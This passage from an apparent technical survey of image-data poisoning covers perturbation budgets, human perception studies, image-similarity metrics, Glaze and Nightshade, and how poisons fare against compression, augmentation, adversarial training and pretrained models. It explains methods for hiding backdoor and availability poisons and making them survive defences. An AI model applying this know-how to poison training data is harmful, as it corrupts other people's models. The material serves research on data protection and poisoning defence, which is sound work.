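| Targeted or backdoor attacker | yes, if anyone inspects the data | only enough to accept the label | the model should work normally otherwise |
| Saboteur lowering accuracy | yes, if anyone inspects the data | only enough to accept the label | training should fail |
| Owner of personal photographs or art | no | yes | training by scrapers should fail |
| Owner with authorised users | no | usually | training should fail without the key |

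Papers use the word "utility" for several of these things. For Huang and colleagues, it means that a selfie still works as a profile picture. In *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), it means that a poisoned image generator still makes good pictures for ordinary users. Readers therefore need to check what a paper measured when it claims that an attack "preserves utility".

Machines also use images for tasks other than training, such as captioning. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool artists can use to stop image generators from imitating their style. Its developers found that a captioning program could still describe the protected artworks correctly. They think this is because the tool mainly alters stylistic features and leaves the content alone.

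ε is a poor guide to the third cost, since noise of the same size can do very different amounts of damage to training. What ε might plausibly predict is how the picture looks.

### Can people see a change of 8/255?

Papers often use a citation or a few sample pictures to support the claim that perturbations bounded by 8/255 are invisible. *When Priors Backfire* (2026), for example, prints extra images as confirmation that its noise is imperceptible. Wang and colleagues also looked at pictures but concluded that the usual limit of 8/255 "does not guarantee imperceptibility to humans", and they set ε to 4/255 for their main comparisons.

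Asking people who have no stake in the answer is a better test. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people online. Each participant first saw an untouched photograph and one altered by 8/255, then a pair that differed by only 1/255, as a warning that some cases would be hard. The participants then judged 50 images, made from ten bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, each in an untouched version and in versions altered by 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

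| Largest change | How often people said the image was altered |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | almost never |
| 4/255 | more than half the time |
| 8/255 | more than 80% of the time |

A high detection rate doesn't prove much by itself, because a participant who called every image altered would score 100%. But the same participants missed nearly all the changes of 1/255, so they weren't doing that.

The study used test-time attacks, not poisons. The result is still relevant because both kinds of noise usually come from projected gradient descent inside the same ball, but the 80% may not carry over exactly, since patterns of equal size can differ in visibility. The participants had also just seen an example of 8/255 noise, knew they were looking for it, and saw five versions of each bird. A labeller sorting photographs into species has none of these advantages and would probably miss more.

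People may also notice a change without minding it. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and altered images side by side. They scored each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that wasn't annoying, and 3 if the difference was annoying. The average score stayed below 2 for changes of up to 8 steps and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32. Someone protecting a holiday photo would probably accept a 2, but an attacker facing a careful inspector would want a 1.

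Two recent poisoning studies found people much easier to fool. Duan and colleagues attacked the stage of training in which an image generator learns from human preferences. Annotators see two pictures for the same prompt and choose the better one. The attacker submits a good picture with hidden changes of up to 8/255, paired with a deliberately worse picture, and relies on the annotators to overlook the changes and prefer the first.

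In a blind test with 120 such pairs and three annotators per pair, the annotators preferred the poisoned picture in 91.67% of pairs and flagged only one pair (0.83%) as anomalous. Individual annotators flagged between 0.83% and 7.5%, compared with 0% to 5% for a set of images that showed the attacker's chosen concept openly and had no hidden noise, so the noise increased suspicion very little. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small. The high preference rate is also less impressive because the alternative pictures were worse by design.

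Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, put triggers into AI-generated training images. They told 20 people what backdoor triggers typically look like, then asked them to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. The participants were wrong 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing.

This doesn't contradict the bird survey, because Xiang and colleagues don't limit how much each pixel changes. They limit how much the image generator's internal representation changes halfway through generation, and the later steps turn the altered representation into an ordinary-looking image. They also point out that generated images have flaws that make a trigger harder to recognise. Their result is evidence that a poison can be hard to spot, but not that a perturbation of 8/255 is hard to spot.

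Some changes within 8/255 may alter what people think a picture shows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) includes a picture of a house that an attack altered to be classified as a road, and one of a sea altered to be classified as a mountain. According to the note, the attacked classifier matches human perception unusually well, so fooling it required changes that people could also see as the new class. The evidence is the authors' own reading of selected images, with no panel of viewers. If they are right, a limit of 8/255 doesn't guarantee that a poisoned image's label stays correct, at least for small or ambiguous pictures.

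Perturbations bounded by 8/255 are not always invisible. People who expect noise and have seen an example can often find it. Annotators who are busy with another task and never see the original, which is probably the more common situation in data collection, are less likely to notice it, but there is little evidence for this. A limit of 4/255 is safer, though some people can still see the perturbation.

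### What PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure

Asking people to judge how altered images look is slow, so most papers report computed scores instead. The three most common scores each compare an altered image with its original.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) starts from the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes over all d colour values:

MSE = (1/d) Σ δᵢ²  and  PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

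with each change δᵢ in steps from 0 to 255. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher score means a smaller change. If every value moves by 8 steps, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. Halving all the changes adds about 6 dB.

For images of a given size, setting an ℓ2 budget is the same as setting a minimum PSNR, so PSNR has the same limitations as a measure of appearance. The black-to-white pixel change from the first section also gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB, though it looks nothing like faint noise over the whole image.

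Liu and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that a PSNR above 30 dB and an SSIM above 0.95 indicate a high-quality image. Every change of up to 8/255 has a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, so meeting the PSNR threshold doesn't show that an 8/255 poison is hard to see. Even the images that Wang and colleagues altered by up to 16/255 averaged 30.74 dB, since most of their colour values changed by less than the maximum.

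SSIM (structural similarity index measure) compares the two images one small window at a time, often 11 pixels across. For each window the program computes the mean brightness μ and the variance σ² in both images, along with the covariance σₓᵧ, which measures how far the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The score for the window is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)],

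where C₁ ≈ 6.5 and C₂ ≈ 58.5 are constants that prevent division by nearly zero. Identical windows score 1, and the program averages the scores over the image.

An example with three grey patches shows why SSIM and PSNR can disagree. Every pixel in each patch changes by exactly 8 steps. In the first patch, every pixel gets brighter. In the other two, the changes are a random mix of +8 and −8. The second patch is strongly textured, like grass (standard deviation 40), and the third is nearly even, like clear sky (standard deviation 2).

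| Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey patch brightened by 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |
| Random ±8 on strong texture | 30.1 dB | 0.98 |
| Random ±8 on a nearly even patch | 30.1 dB | 0.51 |

All three changes have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size. SSIM scores them differently because the noise adds a variance of 64, which is much smaller than the grass's variance of 1,600 but much larger than the sky's 4.

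LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses a neural network that has already learned to recognise images. The program works as follows:

1. It runs both images through the network and records the internal values at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, it treats the values as a list and scales the list to length 1.
3. It subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and squares and adds up the results.
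4. It averages over the positions in each layer and adds the layers together.

Researchers chose the weights to make the score agree with people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A score of 0 means no difference, and lower is better.

Duan and colleagues report all three scores for their 8/255 poisons, which they made from the output of two image generators.

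| Score | Images from Z-Image-Turbo | Images from Flux.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 35.44 dB | 36.02 dB |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.903 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 |

By the rule of thumb, these poisons pass comfortably on PSNR but fail on SSIM. The PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 4 steps per value, half of what the budget allows. The Flux.1 images score slightly worse than the other set on LPIPS, but better on PSNR and SSIM.

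Deciding whether an LPIPS of 0.22 is good is harder still. Duan and colleagues call it a relatively small perceptual shift, and their annotators hardly noticed anything. *Glaze* describes its own changes at an LPIPS budget of 0.2 as clearly visible. The two papers changed different kinds of images in different ways, and may have used different versions of the score, so both descriptions could be accurate. If they are, an LPIPS value doesn't mean the same thing from one paper to another.

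Duan and colleagues optimised their poisons to change a network's internal description of an image while barely changing the pixels. LPIPS measures changes in this kind of description, so it may exaggerate how different the poisons look to a person. The annotators' responses would fit this explanation, though nobody asked them to compare a poison with its original.

Attacks with the same ε can also score alike on some similarity measures and differently on others. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) compares several ways of protecting face photographs at 8/255. Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise and the paper's own method have almost the same PSNR (32.9 and 32.7 dB) and SSIM (0.912 and 0.917), but their LPIPS scores are 0.104 and 0.161. A third method reaches an LPIPS of 0.240. Huang and colleagues' noise is fine-grained, the paper's own noise varies more smoothly, and the third method's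 noise has a structured pattern. Another method uses an ℓ2 budget instead and moved a colour value by as much as 43.7 steps.

Colour causes a different kind of disagreement between metrics. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a method for preventing people from turning someone's photograph into a fake video, makes its changes in a colour space designed to follow human vision. Its SSIM of 0.80 is the worst of the six methods it compares, but its LPIPS of 0.200 is third best. The authors argue that PSNR and SSIM penalise colour shifts that people hardly notice. This is plausible, but they have an obvious reason to prefer a metric on which their method does better, and they offer no test with viewers here to support the claim.

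PSNR is calculated from MSE, but the two can rank methods differently when averaged over several images. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tests its noise on 100 CIFAR-10 images and comes first on PSNR but not on MSE. This can happen because PSNR is logarithmic, so a few nearly perfect images can raise the average considerably. Suppose one method has an MSE of 1 on one image and 100 on another, and a second method has 25 on both. The first method has the better average PSNR (38.1 against 34.2 dB) but the worse average MSE (50.5 against 25).

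*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) concluded that simple distance measures can't guarantee that a poison stays similar to its original, and that keeping it similar seems to require careful inspection by eye. Newer scores haven't removed the need for inspection.

### Why the same ε looks different on different pictures

The sky and grass example also roughly matches what people see. Noise is easier to notice on an even surface than in grass, fur or gravel, where it blends with existing variation. Using one ε for a whole dataset therefore makes the noise much more visible in some images than in others. A portrait against a white wall may look dirty at an ε that leaves a forest looking unchanged. Even within one photograph, an ℓ∞ budget allows the same change in the sky as in the trees.

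*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) disputes the claim that attacks are always imperceptible, noting that visible flaws appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks. Its method hides the changes in busy parts of the picture. An attacker can do this within an ordinary ℓ∞ ball by leaving the smooth areas alone, but the bound gives the attacker no reason to.

How visible the noise is also depends on the size at which the picture is displayed. A phone that shows a 2,048-pixel-wide photograph at a width of 512 averages roughly 4 × 4 pixels into one. If the noise is an independent ±8 steps at each pixel, averaging 16 values cuts its typical size to 8/√16 = 2 steps, but a pattern that varies slowly across the picture stays at 8 steps. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that people must enlarge them to see them comfortably. At a width of 512, each original pixel becomes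 a 16 × 16 square, so the noise appears as coloured blocks.

Sample images in a paper can therefore make a perturbation look more or less visible than it is, depending on their printed size. Participants in Redgrave and Czajka's survey saw 224 × 224 pixel photographs, and the result might have been quite different for a 12-megapixel photograph viewed on a phone.

### Budgets based on perception

If a norm tracks appearance badly, one answer is to replace it with a score that does better. *Glaze* uses LPIPS in this way. The tool first makes a copy of the artwork in a different style, for example as an oil painting by Van Gogh. It then looks for a small change δ to the original x that makes a network describe the result much as it describes the copy. With Φ for the network's description and x_T for the copy, it minimises

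‖Φ(x_T) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0).

The perceptual budget is p, and the paper's standard setting is p = 0.05. While LPIPS stays below p, the second term is zero, so the tool can change the image without penalty. Above p, the penalty grows with the excess at a rate set by α. An image generator that later trains on the altered artwork should learn the wrong style.

*Nightshade* (2023) turns the same idea into an attack. To make an image generator produce cats when someone asks for dogs, the attacker takes real, correctly captioned photographs of dogs and alters each one so that the network represents it like a generated image of a cat. The altered photographs must look natural to human reviewers and pass software that checks whether images match their captions. The budget is p = 0.07, and each 512 × 512-pixel image takes about 94 seconds to make.

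A perceptual budget fixes some problems with an ℓ∞ budget. It allows larger changes where they affect the perceptual score less. It also doesn't limit how much each colour value can change, a limit that makes a slight brightening "too large" under ℓ∞. Both budgets are stricter than they may seem. The error-minimising noise in *Unlearnable Faces* stays within 8/255 but has about twice the LPIPS that *Glaze* allows.

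But the limit is soft. If an image has an LPIPS of 0.06 and p is 0.05, the penalty is 0.01 × α, and the program will accept that penalty whenever exceeding p improves the first term by more. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) points out that this doesn't guarantee an image stays within the limit, and that LPIPS doesn't limit the ℓ∞ norm. The researchers wanted to compare Glaze with two other tools at 8/255 but found no way to set that limit in Glaze, so they used its "High" setting and judged by eye that its images looked no more altered than the others.

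LPIPS is also a neural network, and this field studies programs that search for changes a network overlooks. If such a program finds a change that is obvious to people but barely affects the LPIPS score, the budget won't prevent it. A norm can't fail this way because it is just arithmetic, although it may measure the wrong thing. Someone still has to choose the budget, p. *Nightshade* took its value from earlier work, much as poisoning papers did with 8/255, whereas *Glaze* asked the people who would use it.

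### How a data owner should choose ε

The *Glaze* survey is a good model for testing whether artists would accept a perturbation. *Glaze* showed each of 1,156 artists three pairs of original and protected artworks and asked whether they would post the protected version on their own website. Separately, artists rated whether the tool had stopped an image generator from copying a style.

| LPIPS budget p | Protection rated successful | Artists willing to post |
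|---|---|---|
| 0 (no protection) | 4.6% | – |
| 0.03 | – | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | more than 92% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | – |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | about 33% |

Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 gains less than 3 percentage points of protection but loses most of the users. If willingness to post and protection are independent, about 86% of artists (0.92 × 0.933) would both post their work and be protected at 0.05, compared with about 32% at 0.2. The best setting is therefore near the point where protection levels off.

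Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet-100. Their images also carry a hidden ownership mark, which accounts for a little of the change and for the small loss that remains after the noise is removed.

| ε | Accuracy for scrapers | Accuracy for authorised users | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 72.78% | 72.78% | – |
| 4/255 | 6.76% | 72.23% | 41.25 dB |
| 8/255 | 3.77% | 71.92% | 35.54 dB |
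| 16/255 | 1.60% | 71.34% | 30.74 dB |

Random guessing would give 1% accuracy. Noise of 4/255 already removes more than 90% of the accuracy of the scraper's model, so most owners would have little reason to double the noise to lower accuracy by another 3 percentage points.

A sensible procedure starts with picture quality, which the owner can judge directly. They can apply a few values of ε to their own images, including those with the plainest backgrounds, and view the results at the size other people will see to find the largest acceptable ε. They then need evidence of how much protection each smaller value provides, and should use the smallest one that provides enough. The setting can vary between images. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* describes an intensity control and warns that a higher setting makes the poison stronger but generally makes the changes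 more visible, so an artist could use a low setting for a pale watercolour and a high one for a crowded battle scene.

Sometimes no perturbation bound both preserves picture quality and protects the images. The accuracies in the table are for scrapers who train only on protected images. When Wang and colleagues made a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data clean, accuracy recovered to 66.84%. Owners whose older, unprotected photographs are already online may therefore be giving up picture quality for very little protection.

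How much quality is worth giving up also depends on what the owner would do otherwise. A third of the artists in the *Glaze* survey would accept obvious changes to their work, and some said that having their style stolen would be devastating. More than 80% said they already watermarked their work or posted it at reduced resolution, which degrades an image more than most of the perturbations in this literature.

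## Do small perturbations survive ordinary processing and training?

A poison has to keep working after other people process it. A website may shrink and recompress an uploaded picture, and a training program will usually crop and flip it at random, even if nobody suspects poisoning. A developer who does suspect it can also compress the images heavily or train the model to ignore small changes. An attacker who keeps ε low to hide a poison from people may therefore make it easy to erase, even unintentionally.

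### What processing does to a faint pattern

Cropping and flipping move the pattern without weakening it. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border, cuts out a random window of the original size and flips half of the results. The window has 9 × 9 possible positions, each with or without a flip, so each picture has 162 possible versions. A poison tuned to one alignment may do little in the other 161, which probably helps explain why augmentation made most of the attacks in the benchmark experiments less effective.

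Resizing and low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, blend neighbouring pixels. Blending shrinks independent noise but barely affects a pattern that varies slowly across the image. For example, averaging each 2 × 2 block removes a checkerboard of single-pixel squares.

Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values with a weighted sum, usually 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the attacker raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, the sum changes by only 2.39 − 2.35 = 0.04, so the pattern is gone. A pattern that raises all three values by 8 survives, because the grey value also rises by 8.

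JPEG compression separates brightness from colour, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns.

In JPEG compression, a grey pattern of random +8s and −8s gives each wave in a block a strength of about 8. At quality 50, the standard tables round the finest waves to multiples of roughly 50 to 120, so the noise disappears unless it pushes the picture's existing value to a different multiple. At quality 90, the steps are a fifth as large, and much of the noise survives. Brightening the whole block by 8 changes the flat wave by 64, which survives even at quality 50 because the step for that wave is only 16.

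JPEG also adds errors, so the compressed picture isn't necessarily closer to the clean original. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined poisons against a technique that teaches an image generator a new concept from a few pictures. Before compression, the poisons' changes to the pictures clustered around two values. Compression at quality 25 replaced this designed pattern with a single bell-shaped curve, like that of random error.

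*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), an early paper on evasion, found that compression often undid small perturbations but not larger ones.

### Attackers who plan for it

All of this assumes that the attacker ignored the processing. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al.) tested poisons made with and without augmentation. Those made without it succeeded every time against a victim who used no augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time against one who cropped and flipped the images. When the attack applied random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons at each step, the optimisation favoured patterns that work in many positions, and success against the augmenting victim rose to 91.3%.

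Random augmentation is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who expects it, as most attackers should. Compression is harder to plan for because rounding gives the attacker no useful gradient, but an attacker can still make use of it. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that earlier invisible triggers fail when the image is compressed, and its own attack uses compression as the trigger. The attacker compresses clean images evenly and poisoned images according to a special map of which regions keep more detail. The backdoor withstands a second round of compression better than older triggers, by a margin that depends on the quality setting and the map.

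### Compression as a deliberate defence

Image Shortcut Squeezing, a 2023 defence, converts the training images to greyscale or compresses them as JPEGs before training. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions against twelve published kinds of unlearnable examples on CIFAR-10. The table shows eight of them, with the paper's own method in the last row.

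| Accuracy on clean images (%), ResNet-18 | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 18.3 | 89.1 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 31.4 | 21.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Linearly separable blocks | 22.7 | 67.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.7 | 38.9 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 25.3 | 27.3 | 80.9 | 40.3 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 25.8 | 66.2 | 81.0 | 59.1 |
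| Stable error-minimising noise | 15.9 | 31.9 | 81.6 | 32.4 |
| Convolution-based blur | 25.5 | 22.9 | 43.3 | 49.3 |
| Spatial and colour noise combined | 13.3 | 10.2 | 28.9 | 25.0 |

Converting images to greyscale removes nearly all the harm from error-minimising noise but doesn't help against several other kinds of perturbation. JPEG compression restored accuracy to between 79% and 82% for eleven of the twelve poisoning methods. The remaining method blurs the images and has no norm limit.

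That is impressive for something any photo editor can do, but the recovery is only partial, since a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reaches about 94% accuracy. Few developers would accept such a loss without a reason to suspect poisoning. A saboteur who forces a victim to compress every image still lowers the victim's accuracy by more than ten points.

Milder compression, which an image might undergo incidentally, has less effect on the perturbations. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined a low-pass filter with JPEG compression at different quality settings.

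| Accuracy on clean images (%) by JPEG quality | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 87.9 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 82.2 |
| Error-minimising noise | 25.5 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 81.9 |
| Linearly separable blocks | 57.5 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| FUSE | 11.0 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 31.6 | 54.6 |

Error-minimising noise still ruins the network's accuracy after compression at quality 90. The noise has almost no effect at quality 10, where the remaining loss of accuracy comes from the compression.

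### Noise that uses every frequency

Cai and colleagues began by observing that noise from older methods relies mostly on fine detail. A low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, alone raised accuracy on linearly separable noise from 13.5% to 54.2%. A high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes, left the older methods about as damaging as before.

They therefore train a network to generate the noise and, at each step, delete a random band of frequencies from the poisoned image. The remaining noise must still mislead a classifier, so the noise can't depend on one band. Another term in the objective rewards noise that spreads its energy over many frequencies, and a third links the effects of the coarse and fine parts. With the filter in place, a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images reached 10.1% accuracy. When they left out the random deletions and the spreading term, it reached 57.4%.

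They kept the ℓ∞ limit at 8/255 in these comparisons, then varied it.

| Limit | Accuracy, no filter (%) | Accuracy, low-pass filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| 4/255 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 8/255 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| 32/255 | 8.5 | 9.1 |

At 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, this noise survived the filter better than error-minimising noise did at 8/255 (23.6%). So filtering doesn't necessarily remove a poison that is small enough to hide, and the frequencies the attacker uses matter more than the poison's size. These experiments altered every training image and used similar noise within each class, which makes it easiest for a pattern to survive. With 10% of CIFAR-10 left clean, accuracy without a filter recovered to 82.9%.

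Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead combined ordinary noise, limited to 8/255, with a constant shift in red, green and blue that is the same for every image in a class. By the calculation above, a flat shift should survive JPEG compression easily, and it did. With the noise alone, accuracy was 12.8%, and compression raised it to 80.7%. With the colour shift alone, accuracy was 20.7%, and compression raised it to only 31.9%.

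But the colour shift has no ℓ∞ limit. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS constrain it instead, and it is added to the 8/255 noise, so the combined change can leave the usual norm ball. The resistance to JPEG comes almost entirely from this shift. It also has an obvious weakness, since adjusting each image's colour channels to a standard average and spread before compression brought accuracy back up to 68.0%.

The contest between protective noise and methods for removing it may have no final winner. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) argues that if a person can still recognise what a picture shows, some function must exist that recovers its content despite the noise, because human vision already does this. Although the paper is about AI editing, its argument applies equally to training. The argument doesn't show developers how to find such a function, but it suggests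 that owners shouldn't count on current noise to resist future models, since they can't update a photograph that someone has already downloaded.

### Training against the whole norm ball

Adversarial training, the evasion defence mentioned earlier, matches a norm budget most closely because it trains the model on the worst change it can find within a chosen radius. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that it also limits the harm from availability attacks.

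The idea behind the proof is short. Let x be a clean image and x + δ the published poison, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If the developer trains with the same radius, the program minimises

max over ‖δ′‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ + δ′), y).

The maximum is taken over a set of changes that includes δ′ = −δ, which turns the poisoned image back into the clean one, so the loss on the clean image can't exceed it. Averaged over all the data, the model's loss on clean images is therefore at most its worst-case loss on poisoned ones. The developer doesn't need to know which images are poisoned, or even whether any are.

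The guarantee has several conditions:

- The training radius must be at least as large as the attacker's ε. If it is larger than necessary, the bound still holds but becomes looser.
- The training ball must contain the attacker's changes. A small ℓ∞ ball doesn't contain a pixel that goes from black to white.
- The labels must be correct.
- The poisoned data must behave like random draws from one distribution. The proof doesn't cover attacks that exploit the order in which training sees the examples.

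The bound is also weak unless the model does well in the worst case. If the model misclassifies 50% of poisoned images under the worst allowed changes, the theorem guarantees only that it misclassifies at most 50% of clean images. Because the bound is on the average error, it does not protect a single target such as the otter.

Tao and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the defence works and what drawback it has. Each example has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak ones, which average +0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. With 40,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 98.7% of the time, because the weak features are informative when combined.

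Now the attacker moves every weak feature by 0.02 towards the other class. A classifier trained on this data learns the weak features backwards, and its accuracy on clean data drops to 9%. With a training radius of 0.02, the weak features become useless because their signal of 0.01 is smaller than the worst-case change of 0.02. The classifier then relies on the strong feature and gets 84%, but the developer gives up the legitimate information in the weak features.

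### What adversarial training achieves in practice

Experiments on CIFAR-10 closely resemble the simple model. Tao and colleagues altered the training images with six different attacks, all limited to 8/255. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 scored between 9.4% and 61.4% on clean images, while adversarial training at the same radius raised this to between 82.8% and 86.7%. Adversarial training on unpoisoned data scored 85.2%, so the poisons did little harm beyond the effect of the defence. The defence itself lowers accuracy, since ordinary training on clean data reached 94.6%.

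Training on random noise within the same ball hardly helped. It is the search for the worst change that makes the difference.

The researchers also varied the training radius against five attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The best radius was about 0.4 for two attacks that give each class a single optimised pattern and about 0.25 for two that tailor the noise to each image. A radius of about 0.1 removed much of the effect of random class patterns. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit, and lose less clean accuracy, with a radius smaller than the attacker's, but they give up the guarantee.

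Adversarial training restored accuracy to about 83–84% against autoregressive noise, which has an ℓ2 limit, in both of the 2026 papers that tested it, probably because the noise is spread thinly over the whole image. Against the one-pixel shortcut, which concentrates its change in one place, adversarial training reached 40.3% in one paper and 11.1% in the other. JPEG compression, which no theorem supports, reached 80.9%.

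Poison designers have adapted to this defence too. Robust error-minimising noise, from 2022, is designed to keep the loss low even after the trainer adds the worst change within its own radius. This can work if the trainer's radius is smaller than the noise. Otherwise, the trainer can subtract the noise, and the theorem applies. In the table above, adversarial training recovered only 59.1% against this noise and 32.4% against its "stable" successor.

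Cai and colleagues report an even more striking figure, 10.8% accuracy after adversarial training on their noise, compared with 85.0% on clean data. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't apply if the training radius was below 8/255. If the radius was 8/255 or more, the theorem implies that the model also did very badly in the worst case on poisoned data. A developer could detect this poor performance by attacking the model on held-out images from the same source.

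### A version for targeted attacks

Since the theorem doesn't protect individual images, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, changed the attack that the model practises against. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It splits the batch at random into pretend poisons (three quarters of the images in the main experiments) and pretend targets.
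2. It gives the targets a false label, the one most common among the pretend poisons.
3. It runs five steps of a poisoning attack, usually gradient matching, to change the pretend poisons within the norm ball.
4. It trains the model on all the images with their correct labels.

The model thus trains on many attempts to link a poison to a target and learns to resist them. In these tests, the attackers knew about the defence and made their poisons with a network trained the same way. The success rate of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 0%, and that of MetaPoison from 69.5% to 10%. Each attack had only 20 trials, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

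The next comparison uses bullseye polytope, with 1% of the data poisoned at 16/255 and a victim who retrains only the last layer.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Training against pretend poisons | 10% | 88.6% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% |
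| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% |

Doubling the radius of ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy by another 19 points and added no measurable protection. Training against poisons reduced accuracy much less, though it took about 40 minutes instead of 8.

The last two rows are filters that remove images that form suspicious groups in the network's internal representations. They did best here, but the conditions suited them, because the attack makes many poisons resemble one target and Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons. The filters gave much weaker protection against gradient matching on a network trained from scratch.

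The method also works poorly when the attacker's options don't form a simple norm ball. Against a visible 4 × 4 patch, training on the worst patch the program could find lowered attack success only from 69.9% to 62.7%. Pasting in random pieces of other training images lowered it to 25.8% and took much less time.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of the experiments so far train a network from random parameters. Developers often fine-tune instead, which means they take a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own data. Such a network already recognises fur, wheels and wings, so it can learn the new task with less reliance on a shortcut.

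*When Priors Backfire* tested this by making CIFAR-10 unlearnable with several published methods and fine-tuning every layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on the result. All the noise in the table stays within standard limits, and the last row is the paper's own method, BAIT.

| Accuracy on clean images (%) | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | – | 84.1 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4 | 61.8 |
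| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.7 | 82.7 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2 | 74.5 |
| Linearly separable blocks | 13.5 | 54.2 |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.3 | 23.2 |
| BAIT | 10.2 | 14.4 |

One method that looked nearly perfect against networks trained from scratch lowered the pretrained network's accuracy by less than two points. Fine-tuning on clean images reached only 84.1%, about ten points below what the same kind of network reaches from scratch. The fine-tuning was therefore evidently quite gentle, which may have limited how much of the noise the network learned. Pretraining is the more likely cause of the small drop, though, because the network's resistance to the noise declined steadily when the researchers replaced pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time.

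Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that the effect of unlearnable noise depends mostly on the early layers. They loaded pretrained parameters into a ResNet-18, froze two of its four blocks of layers and trained the rest on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 79.3% when the first two blocks were frozen and 12.4% when the last two were, compared with 13.9% when the network was trained from scratch. Clean data gave 90.5% with the first two blocks frozen, so the partly frozen network could still learn the task well.

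They again explain this in terms of frequency. Early layers trained on natural photographs respond mainly to coarse structure, while the noise is relatively strong in finer detail. In the frozen early blocks, the network's representations of a clean image and its noisy copy were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction). Little of the noise therefore reaches the later layers. A pretrained network seems to work partly as a low-pass filter, without the developer having to add one.

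Making the noise with a pretrained network helps the owner only if the scraper uses the same network, and the owner has no way to know which one the scraper will choose. The noise held accuracy to 28% when the scraper started training from the same parameters, but accuracy was 45% or higher when the starting parameters came from other training runs.

BAIT makes a pattern for each class that must cause a pretrained network to predict that class whatever the image shows. The pattern for "cat", for example, must make the network classify a dog, and eventually even a lorry, as a cat. Meanwhile, BAIT keeps retraining the network on correctly labelled images, so the pattern has to work even as the network learns from their real content. On the pretrained network, accuracy was still only 27.5% after JPEG compression at quality 20, but it rose to 68.1% at quality 10.

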